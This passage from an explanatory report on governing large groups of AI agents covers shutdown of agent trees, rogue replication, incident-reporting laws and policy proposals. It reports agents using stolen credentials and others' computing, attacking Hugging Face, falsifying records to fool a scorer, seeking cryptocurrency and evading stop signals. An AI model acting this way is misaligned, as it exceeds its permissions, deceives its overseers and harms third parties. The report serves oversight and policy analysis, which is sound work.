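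A simpler version seems more practical for now. The official could allow the whole tree of agents ten emails and no deletions, without estimating any probabilities. This limit gives no figure for the total risk, and it counts a polite question to a transport authority the same as a message to every resident. But software can enforce it exactly, and the official can understand it.

### Stopping a tree

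A sub-agent usually runs in its own session, so ending its parent may not end it. OpenClaw lets sub-agents continue after their parent finishes or times out. An explicit stop command does reach the agents further down, and if some fail to stop, OpenClaw reports how many. Restarting the system may not stop them, because OpenClaw can resume unfinished sub-agents afterwards. This is useful after a crash but may surprise an owner who restarted the system to get rid of them.

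Anthropic says that an interrupt in Managed Agents reaches every agent with an active session unless the user names a particular one. It also says that an interrupt doesn't end a workflow running in the background. The interrupt may only pause the workflow, so a user who assumes that everything has finished could later find it running again.

Some of what agents set up can keep working after all the agents have stopped. A login key works until it expires or someone revokes it. A background program like the two that Ash started can keep running without a model, and a scheduled job can start a new agent the next day.

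Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it to its sub-agents. If the official stops agents one by one while the rest can still start new ones, replacements may appear faster than he or she can remove them. It is safer to block new agents first, then revoke credentials, then stop the agents and their background programs. The official can then compare what is still running with a list of everything the tree started.

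Recursive shutdown depends on the orchestrator, which may have crashed or be following a hostile page's instructions, so Reid and colleagues also recommend a fixed lifespan for each agent. If a sub-agent's permission to run expired after ten minutes unless renewed, an abandoned one would run for ten minutes at most. The worm segments at Xerox PARC similarly shut down after repeatedly receiving no messages from the others. However, a brief fault in the renewal service could stop a thousand healthy agents.

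The Singapore report says that agents must not be able to tamper with the stop mechanism, which should operate outside their control. It also recommends milder measures, such as slowing, pausing or isolating an agent, and ways to reverse its actions. These measures matter because a sudden stop can itself do damage. An agent halted halfway through updating a customer's records may leave them inconsistent, and nobody can recall an email once it is sent.

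The report reflects broad agreement among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but it describes its findings on managing agents as exploratory. Like the Australian report, it offers little evidence of how well shutdown works on a large tree of agents. A company could test this by stopping a busy test system without warning and counting what was still running a minute later.

### When agents obtain their own resources

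All these limits assume that agents get computing power, money and permissions from someone who can take them away. But agents have already looked for these resources elsewhere. OpenAI's agents turned to a Modal customer's environment and other people's login keys in July, and Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency.

A budget doesn't include work that agents do on someone else's machine or charge to a stolen account. A copy that an agent starts outside the system isn't subject to the spawning limit and doesn't receive stop signals. Wang's governor can't refuse an action if the agent uses a stolen key and never asks for approval. Revoking the official's own credentials would still work, but the official can't revoke anyone else's.

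In the extreme case, which Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, an agent copies itself, finds computing power and avoids shutdown, and the copies keep running without anyone's permission. They place this at the edge of what a company that uses agents can control. They suggest capping resources and choosing a model that isn't capable enough to replicate. Both measures have to be in place beforehand, and choosing a less capable model means giving up some useful ability.

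The July agents didn't get that far. They still ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its own runs. If an agent set up a downloadable model on a stolen cloud account, its original developer couldn't stop it this way. The cloud company could still shut down the account if it noticed. But Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, no central authority can issue identities to all agents or order them to stop.

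## Laws and proposals for large groups of agents

Nobody has general authority to stop agents on the open internet. American states have so far taken the more modest step of requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. California was the only state with such a law in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and its officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

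### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

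| | California | New York | Illinois |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits a year later) |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after good reason to believe it happened |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

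In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek the Illinois fines, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have done something such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
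- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to bring out such deception don't count.

The definition doesn't mention agents that start other agents, so a group of 1,200 has to meet the same test as one agent. It also leaves out most of the runaway spending and copying described earlier. If the city official's 1,111 agents overloaded a transport authority's website, nobody would have to report it to the state.

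### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack?

The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the deception clause could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the clause's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it unclear whether the attack met them all.

At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Investigators have since found that some agents falsified their records, so deception is now easier to show. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a test's scorer isn't part of its "controls or monitoring". The exception for evaluations is a smaller obstacle, since OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking ability.

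Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do. A regulator would probably find the condition met if they agreed with Cotra that the events of July were a major step towards an AI takeover, but might not if they agreed with Newport that OpenAI had simply been sloppy.

Jonathan Snow, of the California governor's emergency services office, said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The finding about falsified records came out sixteen days later. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation.

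If the attack had qualified, the deadline would have depended on what counted as discovering it. The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force, but their 72-hour rule is a useful comparison.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | 72-hour deadline | California's deadline |
| :- | :- | :- |
| June 27: agents were using a message board | June 30 | July 12 |
| By July 6: agents had taken control of the package store | July 9 | July 21 |
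| July 20: the agents had Hugging Face's credentials | July 23 | August 4 |

OpenAI made the incident public on July 21, so a deadline counted from July 20 wouldn't have sped up disclosure. A report by June 30 would have reached officials nine days before the attack began. But a message board, or even control of the package store, is weak evidence of a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report yet. Arnold and Llerena object to this feature of the laws because a company often has to investigate before it can tell whether an incident meets the definition, and the main purpose of reporting is to find that out.

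California requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A complete report from OpenAI could have left out how many agents took part and how long they had gone unnoticed.

The deception clause covers only deception aimed at the model's developer, so it would also not cover the fake identities that an agent used against a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

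A company can also break SB 53 by ignoring its own safety framework, even if it has no incident to report. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework required extra safeguards only for a model that combined high hacking risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Since companies write their own frameworks, they have an incentive to keep them vague.

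The Illinois audits could help with this, because an outside auditor will check each large developer's compliance and internal controls. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. But an annual audit can come many months after an incident, and it checks whether the company followed its framework, not what in training made the agents misbehave.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required audits and a kill switch. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July attack. The audits might have helped, but a kill switch probably wouldn't have made much difference. OpenAI could already stop its own agents, but it didn't realise it needed to until July 19. The company opposed SB 1047 but now wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to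 toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The EU AI Act and California's new bills

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no separate rules for agents that start other agents. A recital in the Act's non-binding introduction lists models that copy themselves among the risks to watch. The binding rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might have applied to the July agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but not to the roughly 95% that ran on an unreleased model.

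California lawmakers introduced several AI bills on December 7, 2026. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes two of them in detail. He thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27 is much more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models in AI research. It would also let the government restrict how fast AI abilities advance. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the whole package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

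None of these measures limits the number of agents a model can start. A cap on computing power would limit the number indirectly, since running a thousand agents takes a lot of computing power. A shutdown plan could also help if it covered every agent in a tree and the background programs they left running.

### Outlawing large swarms

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He reasons that agents need a person in the loop and that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten". He also cites reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a site for sharing code, in May and later got into Australian government websites.

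Davenport gives no evidence for the number ten. The closest thing to a test comes from programming, where RedMonk (2026) describes Gas Town, a tool for managing 20 to 30 coding agents. Its creator discourages anyone with fewer than ten agents from using it. This suggests that a programmer can handle about ten agents without special software, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the programmer misses.

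The number also depends heavily on what the person has to check. If each agent acts once a minute and checking an action takes 15 seconds, one person can check everything that four agents do. If software picks out one action in ten for review, the same person can cover forty agents, but has to trust the software's choices. Davenport doesn't want to rely on automated monitors, so his limit may be too high for fast agents.

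A limit of ten would also fail to address many dangers. Single agents caused the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, although communication clearly made the July attack worse.

A ban would rule out some very useful work, such as Anthropic's search for software flaws and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Some of this work could be done more slowly with fewer agents. The thousand agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 2 billion tokens. Ten agents working at the August team's rate of at least 230,000 tokens an hour each would need about five weeks to write that many. That delay is tolerable for a proof, but much less so when the aim is to find security flaws before attackers do.

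Swarms are hard to define in law. A ban on deliberately connecting agents wouldn't have covered OpenAI's July agents, which the company meant to work alone. A ban on running many agents at once would cover ordinary services with thousands of customers. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the July group wasn't a swarm. In his usage, each member of a swarm reacts to its neighbours, whereas the OpenAI agents developed shared norms and institutions, like a tribe. He may be overestimating how organised they were, since few agents used some of these conventions. But he is right that a legal definition based on how flocks of birds behave could miss such a group.

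Regulating what a large group of agents can access would make more sense. The law could allow a thousand agents in closed sandboxes and require live monitoring or a licence if they have internet access. Someone would have to test the sandboxes instead of relying on the developer's word, because OpenAI would have said in June that its agents were isolated.

### Full autonomy and limited delegation

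In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face focus on control rather than the number of agents, arguing that the risks to people grow as a user gives up more control to an agent. In their ranking of systems by how much control a person keeps, agents that can write and run new code of their own leave the person the least. They think nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and they prefer systems in which people keep some control.

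The July attack on Mitchell's own employer fits this argument. But most programming agents now write and run code, so it matters which limits still count as human control. Requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the agents' value, and people stop reading the requests carefully. If limits set in advance are enough, the proposal is much easier to accept, but it then depends on sandboxes and permissions working properly.

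Supporters of an open web for agents also rely on limits set in advance. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an authenticated agent instead. The agent would identify itself and the person it acts for. The website would publish its rules and restrict agents only as much as needed to prevent a concrete harm.

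They argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers and brokers, such as comparing prices or challenging unfair charges. Today websites can block these agents almost at will, and developers look for ways around the blocks. In a pending case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a court has moved towards requiring permission from both the user and the website.

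This argument works well for one agent acting for one person, but less well for large groups. The official is entitled to read a transport authority's website, but couldn't make 13,332 requests in ten minutes. Older American cases don't settle how much is too much. A court stopped one company whose program generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Those 13,332 requests would exceed that share on any site that handles fewer than about 890,000 a day. But in a later case over mass emails to Intel's staff, a court rejected the claim because the sender hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. Pattison and colleagues' own principles would let a website slow the official's agents down, and a shared limit for all of one person's agents would be a fair way to do it.

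The two positions are closer than they look. Delegation determines what an agent may access, and Mitchell and her colleagues ask how much control a person still has once the agent has that access.

### Slowing down

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls for slower development of the most powerful models. Mission Local reports that by September, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. That month, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

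A slower pace makes sense if more time would let safety work catch up. The July attack only partly supports this. OpenAI needed more research to train agents that stop when a task is broken. But it could have closed the shared package store and watched its evaluations without new research, and a company that slows down but leaves such gaps open is still dangerous.

A voluntary slowdown is also fragile, because a company that ignores it can gain an advantage. SB 27 would make slowing down compulsory in California. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but says he wouldn't have a year ago, when he would have worried more about clumsy or excessive limits. He now thinks the situation is urgent enough to accept that risk.

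### Compulsory investigations

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes how these investigations would work. Independent researchers would lead or closely review them, and could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

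This is much more than METR's investigators got at OpenAI. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation. METR has plenty of other cases to start with, since a report it published in May documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR's proposal depends on companies agreeing to it. Arnold and Llerena want to give the authorities investigative powers and extend mandatory reporting to unexpected behaviour and security failures that haven't hurt anyone. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, favours mandatory audits. He points out that the investigators at OpenAI barely addressed the company's organisational failures.

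A company that must report incidents may stop looking for them if it expects to be punished for whatever it finds. Anthropic discovered its own incidents through a search that no law required. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping reports confidential, letting companies combine minor incidents, and accepting a short notice first with details later. A law could also require companies to search for incidents and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealing them.

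In a PBS interview by Brangham and Norris, the AI researcher Gary Marcus calls for industry standards that change over time, as in finance, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. Existing law fits such cases poorly. Robert Tappan Morris could be convicted because he had intentionally accessed other people's computers, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's. A duty to use working sandboxes and monitor agents would avoid the question of intent, though prosecutors would still have to decide who in a large company had failed to carry it out.

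### Enforcement and downloadable models

The proposals differ most in who could enforce them and how anyone would notice a violation.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | How they would detect a violation | Effect on downloadable models |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ban on large swarms | Davenport names nobody | Model providers could count each customer's running agents | Weak, because the provider can't see agents on someone else's machine |
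| No full autonomy | Mainly developers | Inspect what a system can do without a person | Weak, because users can remove the limits |
| Delegated access | Websites and courts | Look for agents without valid credentials | Fairly good, because credentials can work with any model |
| Slower pace | Companies by agreement, or California under SB 27 | Measure computing power, with no need to find swarms | None on models already released |
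| Investigations | Companies now, a government body if compulsory | Incident logs and outside reports | Limited, because the developer has no logs of other people's use |

Counting agents would be easiest for the company that provides the model, but OpenAI had the necessary data in July and still took eleven days to notice the second message board. Credentials for agents wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much either, because its attackers used stolen credentials.

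Downloadable models weaken the state laws as well. SB 53 applies to whoever trained a very large model, so someone who downloads one and runs a thousand copies has no duty to report anything, and the developer may never hear about it. Wiener himself says "the genie is out of the bottle", since anyone can already download and alter many models, including some from overseas. Running a large group of agents still takes a lot of computing power, so cloud companies could check for such groups, but they would have to distinguish them from ordinary heavy use without reading their customers' work.

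For agents with different owners, Baronchelli (*Who governs the swarm?*, 2026) expects that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly but nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. He would divide the powers to govern agents among several institutions, as markets do. He judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. The July attack was simpler in this respect because all the agents belonged to OpenAI.
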